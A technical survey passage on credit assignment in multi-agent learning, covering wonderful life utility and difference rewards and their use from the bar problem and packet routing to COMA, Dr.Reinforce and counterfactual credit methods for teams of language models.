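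These ratios don't directly predict learning time, because the number of trials an agent needs grows with the square of the noise, and the noise changes once attendance becomes uneven. A ratio of 9, for example, suggests about 80 times as many trials. The measured factor of over 30 is larger than all three ratios but smaller than any of their squares. The theory correctly predicted which reward agents would learn faster with, but only roughly by how much.

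The learning settings may account for part of the gap. The 1999 study used the same learning rate and temperatures for all three rewards, but Wolpert and Tumer later found that the team reward worked best at temperatures about ten times as high as those that suited wonderful life utility. Tuning the settings separately for each reward would have made the comparison of speeds fairer.

The effect of team size is harder to attribute to tuning. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* also compares results at week 2,000 for teams of different sizes when only one night counts. The team reward did well with few agents and worse as their number grew, while results with wonderful life utility hardly changed. Equal division did badly at every size.

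### Comparing reference actions

The 1999 study used only absence as the reference. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer compared absence with attending every night and with the average move, a fractional visit to each night. They averaged results over 100 runs with 60 agents, then varied the team size from 40 to 300. The average move performed best, and they concluded that it almost always leads to far better values of G than absence does.

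A simplified calculation shows when each reference should do well. Suppose each agent attends m of the seven nights, and attendance on each night fluctuates independently by a similar, small amount. If the reference differs from the agent's real action by a fraction w of a visit on some night, that night adds noise in proportion to w². Absence differs by a full visit on m nights, so its total noise is proportional to m. Attending every night differs by a full visit on the other 7 − m nights, so its total is proportional to 7 − m. The average move differs by a fraction of a visit on all seven nights, and the squares of those fractions add up to m(7 − m)/7.

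| Reference action | Noise if agents attend 1 night | Noise if they attend 3 | Noise if they attend 6 | Nights whose attendance an agent must know if it attends 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Every night | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Average move | 0.86 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 7 |

Attending every night is therefore a poor reference for agents that go out one night a week, because it adds the fluctuations of the six nights they did not choose. It is a good reference for agents that stay home one night a week. The average move is the least noisy reference in every column, but for agents that attend one night it is only slightly less noisy than absence, and they have to know the attendance on all seven nights instead of one.

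The calculation exaggerates the differences early in learning. If each agent attends exactly one night, extra visitors on one night mean fewer on the others, so these fluctuations largely cancel while attendance is roughly even.

The music-format simulation fits this pattern. Using all four formats was the better reference, and it was also closer to people's real choices than using none. Wolpert and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 agents and averaged each result over 50 runs.

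### Packing items into bins

The same 2004 paper applies wonderful life utility to a problem with no natural agents. The task is to put 20 items into as few bins as possible without exceeding any bin's capacity. Each agent chooses the bin for one item, and G is minus the number of bins in use. During learning, the agents receive rewards based on a smoother version of G that also reflects how full the bins are.

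The comparison included simulated annealing, a standard search method that tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. A combined method used the agents' learned preferences to guide the changes that simulated annealing tried. The table gives the results after 200 steps, over 25 runs.

| Method | Average number of bins | Runs within one bin of the best |
|---|---|---|
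| Wonderful life utility with annealing | 3.3 | 72% |
| Wonderful life utility alone | 3.5 | 64% |
| Simulated annealing alone | 6.0 | 0% |
| Team reward, with or without annealing | 7.8 | 0% |

The reward mattered much more than the search method. With the team reward, the agents did worse than simulated annealing, which uses no learning, although Wolpert and colleagues had tuned the annealing more thoroughly. They estimated that annealing alone would need over 1,000 times as long to match the combined method, but they got this figure by extending a straight line beyond the end of the runs.

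In a larger test with 50 items, wonderful life utility clearly beat the aristocrat utility. This conflicts with the theory of reference actions, under which the aristocrat utility should be the least noisy reward of its type. The program had approximated the aristocrat utility by spreading an item over all the bins. This may be a poor substitute for putting the whole item in one bin, since a bin's value changes abruptly when it overflows.

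The experiment did not include methods designed specifically for bin packing. Wolpert and colleagues presented their method as a general-purpose tool and expected it would rarely be the best choice for a particular problem.

### Routing packets and Braess's paradox

Simulations of packet routing make a different comparison. Most routers use a shortest-path rule, which sends each packet along its own lowest-cost route and ignores the delay that packet causes others.

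In the first routing study, where agents serving the same destination shared a reward, the learning routers had delays 2% to 6% lower than fully informed shortest-path routers. Wolpert and colleagues also describe this result as 36%, the share of the gap between shortest-path routing and their best method that the learners closed. They then call the learners at least 36% better than any learned shortest-path method, which overstates a delay difference of a few per cent.

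Larger gains appeared in networks with Braess's paradox, where adding a link makes everyone's journey slower. Tumer and Wolpert (1999) explain the paradox in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* with an example of six travellers and two roads between the same towns. Each road has a narrow stretch, where the delay is 10 times the number of people on it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is 50 plus that number. With three travellers on each road, everyone's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83.

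Now someone builds a shortcut that lets a traveller use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. Its travel cost is 10 plus the number of people on it. The first traveller to take it has a total cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But the extra load on the second narrow stretch slows down the people already there, and the total cost for all six rises from 498 to 524. Others switch for the same reason, until each of the three routes has two people and everyone's cost is 92.

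Wonderful life utility removes the incentive to start this process. Each traveller's reward is now the negative of the cost they add to the total, so taking the shortcut lowers their reward by 26. Travellers therefore stay on the original roads, and the cost to each remains 83. With only one traveller on the network, the shortcut reduces the cost from 61 to 31, so taking it raises the traveller's reward.

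*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* reports simulations of four networks with and without extra links, with results averaged over 20 runs. The table shows the average cost per packet in one of these networks, where many routers had a choice of links.

| Load at each source | Shortest path: without, with extra links | Learning routers: without, with extra links |
|---|---|---|
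| 2 | 143.6, 124.4 | 143.7, 126.9 |
| 3 | 154.6, 165.5 | 154.9, 151.0 |
| 4 | 165.4, 197.7 | 166.0, 165.6 |
| 6 | 186.7, 205.1 | 187.4, 191.6 |

The study covers 26 combinations of traffic and cost functions across the four networks. Extra links raised the average cost in 18 of them with shortest-path routing, but in only 5 with the learning routers. In the most extreme case, the cost was 32% higher with shortest-path routing than with the learning routers.

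In these results, however, a calculation with full knowledge of the network's loads made some of the learning routers' decisions, because a setting called the steering parameter was 0.5. Without this help, the learners merely matched shortest-path routing on one network and did worse than it on the network in the table. On the other two networks, they needed very little help. The learning method was crude, as it predicted the reward for a choice from the single most similar past case, and the fully informed calculation stood in for a better learning method. The simulations therefore show what routers could gain from pursuing the right goal, but not that these learners could always achieve that gain without help.

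The routing simulations also don't show that wonderful life utility is better than the team reward. A fully informed router that maximises its wonderful life utility for the current moment makes the same choices as one that minimises the current total cost, since both rewards are aligned. The comparison with shortest-path routing therefore tests whether giving routers an aligned goal helps, whereas the bar problem tests whether removing noise from such a goal helps.

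Even the fully informed routers were not optimal, because they ignored the effect of current traffic on later delays. Suppose a single router chooses between two links, and the delay on each depends on the share x of recent packets that the router sent along it. The delay is x² on the first link and x on the second. If the router always picks the link with the shorter delay at the moment, it sends about 62% of its packets along the first. Its long-run average delay is then about 3.5% higher than the minimum, which it would reach by sending 55% that way.

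### Assigning vehicles, weapons and moving robots

All the experiments described so far come from Wolpert, Tumer and their colleagues, who invented the reward. In the bar and bin-packing simulations, the program could also calculate both values of G exactly. Other researchers have mainly used wonderful life utility to assign machines to targets or tasks, an application that Arslan, Marden and Shamma developed in 2007.

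In these problems, several machines may attempt the same task, and each has some probability of success. A task is worth its full value multiplied by the probability that at least one machine succeeds. If a task is worth 10 and two machines have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the first machine alone yields 8, and both together yield 10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) = 9.2. The second machine adds only 1.2, although it would yield 6 alone. This is a form of diminishing returns, so the guarantee of half the best value applies if no value is deducted for acting.

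The largest of these comparisons is Paccagnan and Marden's test on random vehicle-target problems, in which wonderful life utility had the lowest worst-case result of the three rules. The test compared equilibria, so it did not measure how quickly learning agents would find them.

Bakolas and Lee (2020), in *Decentralized Game-Theoretic Control for Dynamic Task Allocation Problems for Multi-Agent Systems*, subtract the cost of reaching a task, such as fuel, from the team's value. Suppose the two robots above have travel costs of 1 and 2. The first robot alone gives the team 8 − 1 = 7, and both together give 9.2 − 3 = 6.2. The second robot's wonderful life utility is 6.2 − 7 = −0.8, so it prefers to have no task. If it later passes closer to the task and its cost falls to 1, joining raises the team's value to 7.2 and gives the robot a wonderful life utility of 0.2.

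The game therefore changes as the robots move. Bakolas and Lee prove that the team's value is an exact potential for the costs at the starting positions, with "no task" as the reference action. They then let the robots renegotiate as they travel, each with an updated estimate of its own remaining cost. An equilibrium assignment may later stop being one, so they design the negotiation to make changes unlikely near the end. They illustrate the method with numerical simulations.

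Akbel and Kalaycıoğlu simulate the defence of naval vessels and include the cost of ammunition. The strongest weapon stops the three types of threat with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and costs 0.95 units. The weakest weapon costs 0.2 units, but it almost never stops the strongest threat and stops the weakest threat only half the time. A good assignment therefore saves the expensive weapons for the threats that need them. They report a higher G for wonderful life utility than for range-restricted rewards, but their payoffs depart from their own formulas, so this is weak evidence about the size of the benefit. They also assume perfect information about the threats.

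The robots in Smyrnakis and Veres's simulations all receive the global reward, so the results are evidence about the learning rule, not wonderful life utility.

These assignment studies all ran in software. A physical robot would have to estimate the subtracted term from what it can sense, and if the error in that estimate depends on the robot's own position, the robot can make the wrong choice. Singh and Brown (2026) address part of this problem for agents that cannot observe one another, but they use proofs and numerical calculations instead of trials on physical machines.

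## Reinforcement learning experiments

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and error, usually without a formula for G like those in the bar and bin-packing simulations. The agents act in a video game or simulator that returns G only for the actions they took. To get G under the reference action, the program has to estimate it with a second network or return to the earlier state and simulate the alternative.

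Most of these methods adjust each agent's policy with a gradient. Subtracting a term that leaves the average gradient unchanged does no harm, and it helps if it also makes individual adjustments less noisy.

### COMA

The best-known method is COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017). It trains a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the team can expect if it takes joint action a in state s and then follows its current policies. Agent i learns from

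A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b) Q(s, b, a_-i),

where π_i(b) is the probability that agent i currently chooses action b. The subtracted term is the same average as in the aristocrat utility, but it covers all future reward instead of one step. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as a difference reward that comes from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

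After each trial, the program changes the policy by the learning signal times ∇log π_i(a_i), the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Call the subtracted average B. It doesn't depend on the action agent i took, so its average effect on the gradient is

Σ π_i(a_i) ∇log π_i(a_i) B = B Σ ∇π_i(a_i) = B ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose drone 2 is at A, drone 1 chooses each site half the time, and a single number controls drone 1's policy, with ∇log π equal to 1/2 after it picks A and −1/2 after it picks B. G is 10 if drone 1 picks A and 14 if it picks B. With G as the learning signal, the adjustment is 5 after A and −7 after B, an average of −1. COMA first subtracts 12, the average of 10 and 14, from G, which makes the adjustment −1 in both cases. Drone 1's policy shifts towards B at the same average rate, but the adjustment no longer varies with its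 choice.

Because the average effect is zero for any policy, COMA can recalculate B as the agent learns. Foerster and colleagues point out that this avoids the self-consistency problem that led Wolpert and Tumer to prefer fixed references. COMA also handles lasting effects. If the warehouse robot always works when the door is closed, Q is 10 for opening the door and 3 for closing it. A robot that chooses each action half the time receives 3.5 for opening and −3.5 for closing.

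These results assume that the critic is accurate. An error in the second term alone would be harmless, but COMA takes both terms from the critic, and an error in the first term can depend on the agent's action. Suppose the critic estimates a value of 9 instead of 14 for drone 1 going to B while drone 2 is at A. Drone 1 then receives 0.5 for going to A and −0.5 for going to B, so it learns the wrong choice. If the first term were the observed reward, drone 1 would receive 0.5 and 4.5 with the same faulty critic, and the average adjustment would still be −1.

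*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also objects that using only the state in COMA's critic is incorrect. When agents see only part of their surroundings, they act on what they have observed so far, which the current state doesn't record.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each action available to the agent being evaluated. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs, while a critic with one output for every joint action would need 100,000. COMA uses the critic only in training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

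Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, in which each agent controlled one unit with a narrow field of view. On average, COMA did significantly better than other methods that train policies with a critic, including versions of COMA with parts removed. Its best teams were competitive with controllers that could see the whole battle.

### Dr.Reinforce and the gap in its proof

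Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argued that COMA's critic is unnecessarily hard to learn. Its training targets include its own estimates, so they keep shifting. Predicting the reward at a single step is ordinary regression. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, therefore takes a difference at every step and adds up the discounted results:

Σ_l γ^l [ G(s_{t+l}, a_{t+l}) − Σ_b π_i(b) G(s_{t+l}, b, a_-i,t+l) ].

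If G is unknown, a version called Dr.ReinforceR uses the observed reward for the first term and a learned model of G for the second.

Castellini and colleagues claim that the agents' policies converge to a local optimum because the subtracted terms do not change the gradient on average. Their proof wrongly treats these terms as constant when it sums over agent i's action at step t. The later terms depend on states that this action helps to produce, which is also the flaw in step-by-step wonderful life utility. Li and colleagues, who developed the difference advantage estimator, show that this return generally biases the gradient, but not when the agents' actions have no effect on how the state changes.

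At each later step, the program subtracts the agent's own average, so the expected difference is zero in every state. On average, only the difference at step t remains, and the later terms add only noise. An agent trained this way therefore learns to raise the immediate reward. With its own average as the reference, the warehouse robot's expected return is zero whether it opens or closes the door, so it learns nothing about the door.

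Castellini and colleagues later accepted that the proof fails when agents act on their own past observations, but maintained that it holds for agents that see the full state. One fix they suggest is to average over a fixed policy instead of the agent's current one. If that fixed policy is "always idle", the robot gets exactly the reward under which it earlier learned to close the door.

The experiments nevertheless went well. In one task, agents on a 10 × 10 grid had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks, and the reward depended on how far each landmark was from the nearest agent. In another, at least one predator had to stay within one cell of a randomly moving prey. The smallest teams had three agents, and each result covers 30 runs. The comparison included COMA, policy gradients with the team reward, a simpler method with a shared critic, and an older method in which each agent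 learns its own estimate of the reward.

Both versions of Dr.Reinforce beat all the other methods on the landmark task, though their lead shrank in larger teams. On the predator task, learning from the team reward worked almost as well, while COMA did very badly. The errors of COMA's critic on the landmark task were sometimes larger than the range of true values. The bias probably did little harm on this task, because a step towards an uncovered landmark raises the reward immediately.

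The team then tested Dr.ReinforceR in StarCraft II, with 10 runs per map. It almost always earned at least as much reward as the other methods, but it still won few games on some of the harder maps. COMA did better on one map. Castellini and colleagues suggest that Dr.ReinforceR's agents may have chosen the most rewarding action at each step and so missed the larger reward for winning. A method that on average ignores delayed reward would behave this way.

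### Trading credit against bias

Subtracting the agent's average only at the current step causes no bias, but it leaves in all the noise that other agents add later. Li and colleagues let the designer choose a compromise. Writing G_{t+l} for the reward l steps ahead and Ḡ_{t+l} for its average over agent i's actions at that step, the difference advantage estimator starts from

Σ_l γ^l ( G_{t+l} − β^(l+1) Ḡ_{t+l} ).

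Setting β to 0 gives the team reward, and setting it to 1 gives Dr.Reinforce's return. For values in between, the subtraction shrinks for rewards further in the future. By the argument above, a reward l steps ahead on average keeps a fraction 1 − β^(l+1) of its proper weight.

| β | Weight kept 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 95% | 100% |
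| 0.9 | 19% | 47% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 26% | 66% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues added this return to MAPPO, a widely used method that normally gives all agents the same learning signal, and ran each experiment five times. In the first experiment, 16 agents played a 16-step game in which only one agent's action counted at each step. Larger values of β worked better, and β = 1 worked best. No agent's action affects what comes next in this game, so the subtraction introduces no bias.

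The second set had three tasks in which three to five agents arranged themselves around landmarks. Teams with β at 0.95 or 1 generally learned faster than teams with the unmodified signal. But teams with β = 1 usually ended up worse than teams with β = 0.95, and sometimes worse than teams with the unmodified signal.

On nine StarCraft II maps, β = 1 was unstable and performed poorly. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the learned model of G, which has to cover far more situations in StarCraft than in the landmark tasks. The best β was 0.6 on the hard maps and 0.3 on the hardest. On the one map where they measured the variance of the learning signal, it was about the same with and without the subtraction, so lower overall variance does not easily explain the gains there.

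They also tried COMA's learning signal within MAPPO, and it did as badly as β = 1. They treat the two as similar ways to apply difference rewards, but the two did badly for different reasons. COMA's average covers only the agent's present action, so an accurate critic would leave no bias. The critic was not accurate, and replacing part of its estimate with rewards observed over the next few steps improved COMA considerably on the three easy maps.

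### Shaping with a different kind of potential

Another way to speed up learning is to add hints to the reward. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), and an agent that moves from s to s' receives an extra

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This Φ is a function of the state, and the designer can choose it freely, for example by giving higher values to states closer to a goal. It differs from the potential in a potential game, which is a function of the joint action.

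If Φ is zero once the task ends, the discounted hints add up to −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state, whatever the agents do. Suppose the warehouse's designer sets Φ to 6 when the door is open and to 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot receives 6 when it opens the door and loses 6 when the task ends, so the total is still 10. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) restates the general theorem that this kind of shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium of a game with many steps. It preserves bad equilibria too, so shaping doesn't make a selfish reward aligned.

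*Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches. In its first game, 20 agents each graze up to six animals on a common pasture. Each animal gains $1,000 in value if the pasture holds at most 80 animals, and the gain falls steadily to $400 at 120. When there are 80 animals, an agent that adds a fifth to its four raises its own earnings from $4,000 to $4,925 but lowers the total for all agents from $80,000 to $79,785.

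In the second game, 100 herds choose among nine pastures that can each feed four herds. As in the bar problem, the best plan crowds most of the herds (68) into one pasture to protect the other eight. The table gives G at the end of training, averaged over 50 runs.

| Reward | Commons, 1 step (best $80,000) | Commons, 12 steps (best $80,000) | Nine pastures (best 11.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life utility | $78,821 | $79,207 | 9.68 |
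| Team reward | $79,367 | $78,657 | 7.23 |
| Team reward, with G under the reference action as Φ | $78,295 | $77,614 | 7.71 |
| Team reward, with hints that give the best plan | $79,560 | $79,247 | 11.73 |
| Each agent's own result | $51,617 | $49,282 | 6.26 |
| Random choices | $59,925 | $59,762 | 6.95 |

With 20 agents on one pasture, the team reward was good enough. Agents rewarded with wonderful life utility learned faster in both versions of the game but performed slightly worse by the end of training in the one-step version. With 100 agents and nine pastures, they reached 82% of the best value, compared with 61% for agents given the team reward.

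The hints in the fourth row gave the best results everywhere, but they specify what each agent should do, so the designer must already have solved the problem. A vaguer hint, favouring the middle pasture, raised the team reward's result to 10.50 when the designer attached it to states. When the designer attached the same hint to actions instead, nearly every agent went to the middle and G fell to 0.47.

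The 12-step commons also breaks the rule about earlier actions, because the reference is the number of animals the agent had at the previous step. This did little harm. If the other agents keep their numbers steady, each subtraction cancels most of the previous step's reward. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, G keeps 10% of its usual weight at every step except the last, where it has full weight, so the agent's total reward still rises with G.

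### Tasks that need several agents at once

Some tasks produce no reward until enough agents take part. Suppose a site adds 12 to G only if three drones survey it together. A lone drone there has a wonderful life utility of zero, and so does each drone in a pair, because G is zero with or without it. If three drones each choose at random among ten sites, all three are at the right one in only 1 trial in 1,000. In every other trial, a drone at the right site gets no indication from either the team reward or wonderful life utility that it was in a useful place.

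As a remedy, Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues proposed in *D++* (2016) to add n imaginary copies of the agent to the joint action and reward the agent with the resulting rise in G divided by n. A lone drone at the site needs two copies, so it receives 12/2 = 6. If a second drone is there, one copy is enough and each drone receives 12. With three real drones, the ordinary difference is already 12 for each. The reward thus guides the drones towards the site before the team has succeeded there. Since the imaginary partners are copies, the method suits teams of identical robots better than teams whose members have different jobs.

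The imagined partners in D++ appear wherever the agent goes, so the added term depends on the agent's own action, and D++ is not aligned with G. Suppose the other two drones can't reach the site worth 12, and our drone could instead survey a site worth 4 alone. It receives 6 for waiting at the first site and 4 for surveying the second, so it waits, and G is 0 instead of 4. D++ is therefore best seen as a hint for exploration. Unlike potential-based shaping, it can change the equilibria.

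### Teams of language models

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to teams of language models, where an agent's action is a whole message. A program cannot list every message a model might have written, so it cannot calculate COMA's average exactly. But the task is often a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the program can rerun the task with one message changed.

The simplest way to measure an agent's contribution is to compare the group's score with and without it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train a pair of agents in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver then gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. The solo answer doesn't depend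 on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its score doesn't bias the gradient. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver instead learns from a mixture of the joint and solo scores.

Li, Tian and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score reduces noise only if that score is a better baseline than zero. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the pair and the lone Solver are equally accurate but succeed independently. If each is right 90% of the time, subtraction lowers the average squared reward, which drives the gradient's noise, from 0.9 to 0.18. If each is right only 20% of the time, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.32, so a single solo answer is a poor baseline on hard problems.

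The gains were small and uneven. With GRPO, a training method that already compares several attempts at the same problem, CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 combinations of model and test. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, it added 1 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. With another training method, its effect on MATH500 ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.4. CCPO also used more computation than the shared reward, and the extra computation may explain part of any gain.

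*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses other messages from the same agent as the reference. Its method, C3, returns to the point where the agent was about to write, samples several alternative messages and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives. This baseline is close to COMA's, but it uses actual outcomes instead of a critic's estimates. Because the conversation up to that point stays fixed and later agents respond to each alternative, a message's lasting effects don't bias its credit.

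The replay is exact only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. That includes the results of tool calls, the contents of any memory and the decisions about who writes next. Restoring the text does not undo changes an agent has made to an outside database.

Chen and colleagues criticise removal, which replaces an agent's message with an empty one, as a reference. They argue that the empty message changes what the later agents read, so the comparison measures the value of the agent's presence instead of the value of its message. But they also show that using this reference shifts the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount. Such a shift does not change the policy gradient on average, and it matters only if the program compares credit between agents or between different points in a run.

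One test of C3's accuracy compared its ranking of alternative messages in a two-agent team with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh runs per message. With four runs per message, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, while a critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. Two independent references of 16 runs each had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest score it could get.

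They then trained two 4-billion-parameter models, one to plan and one to solve, with five training runs per method. MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same score, so it serves as the shared reward. MAPPO uses a critic. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
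| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |

The gain of 8.3 points on MATH500 is much larger than CCPO's, but the easier tests left almost no room for improvement. This experiment also limited answers to 512 tokens (word fragments). When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 and trained one model per method, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points across four tests, compared with 1.2 for MAPPO.

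C3 did not require more compute here. For each problem, it sampled two plans and four solutions to each plan, for a total of 10 messages, whereas eight separate runs of the pair of agents take 16. In the longer setting, it used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

Longer teams are harder. If B runs are divided equally among n alternatives, the noise in one message's credit has variance

σ² n² / (B(n − 1)),

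where σ² is how much the final score varies after a given message. Chen and colleagues stress that the number of agents doesn't appear in this formula. But σ² includes the luck of every agent that writes later, and the first message may matter less when many others follow.

Two halves of the same data agreed less on how to rank the alternatives for the first message as the chain of agents grew longer. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. From two agents to ten, the noise roughly doubled, while the real differences between messages shrank to about a twenty-fifth of their size. By these figures, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 50 times as many runs per message to reach the same correlation as the two-agent chain.

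Each comparison also takes more computation as the chain of agents gets longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists this as C3's main limitation. With four alternatives at every point, four runs per alternative and no sharing of runs between points, a chain of two agents needs 24 messages per problem and a chain of ten needs 760. *COSAC* avoids the extra runs by fitting a model in which each agent contributes a separate amount to the final score. This takes much less computation, but a sum of separate amounts can't represent a message that is useful only in combination with another agent's.
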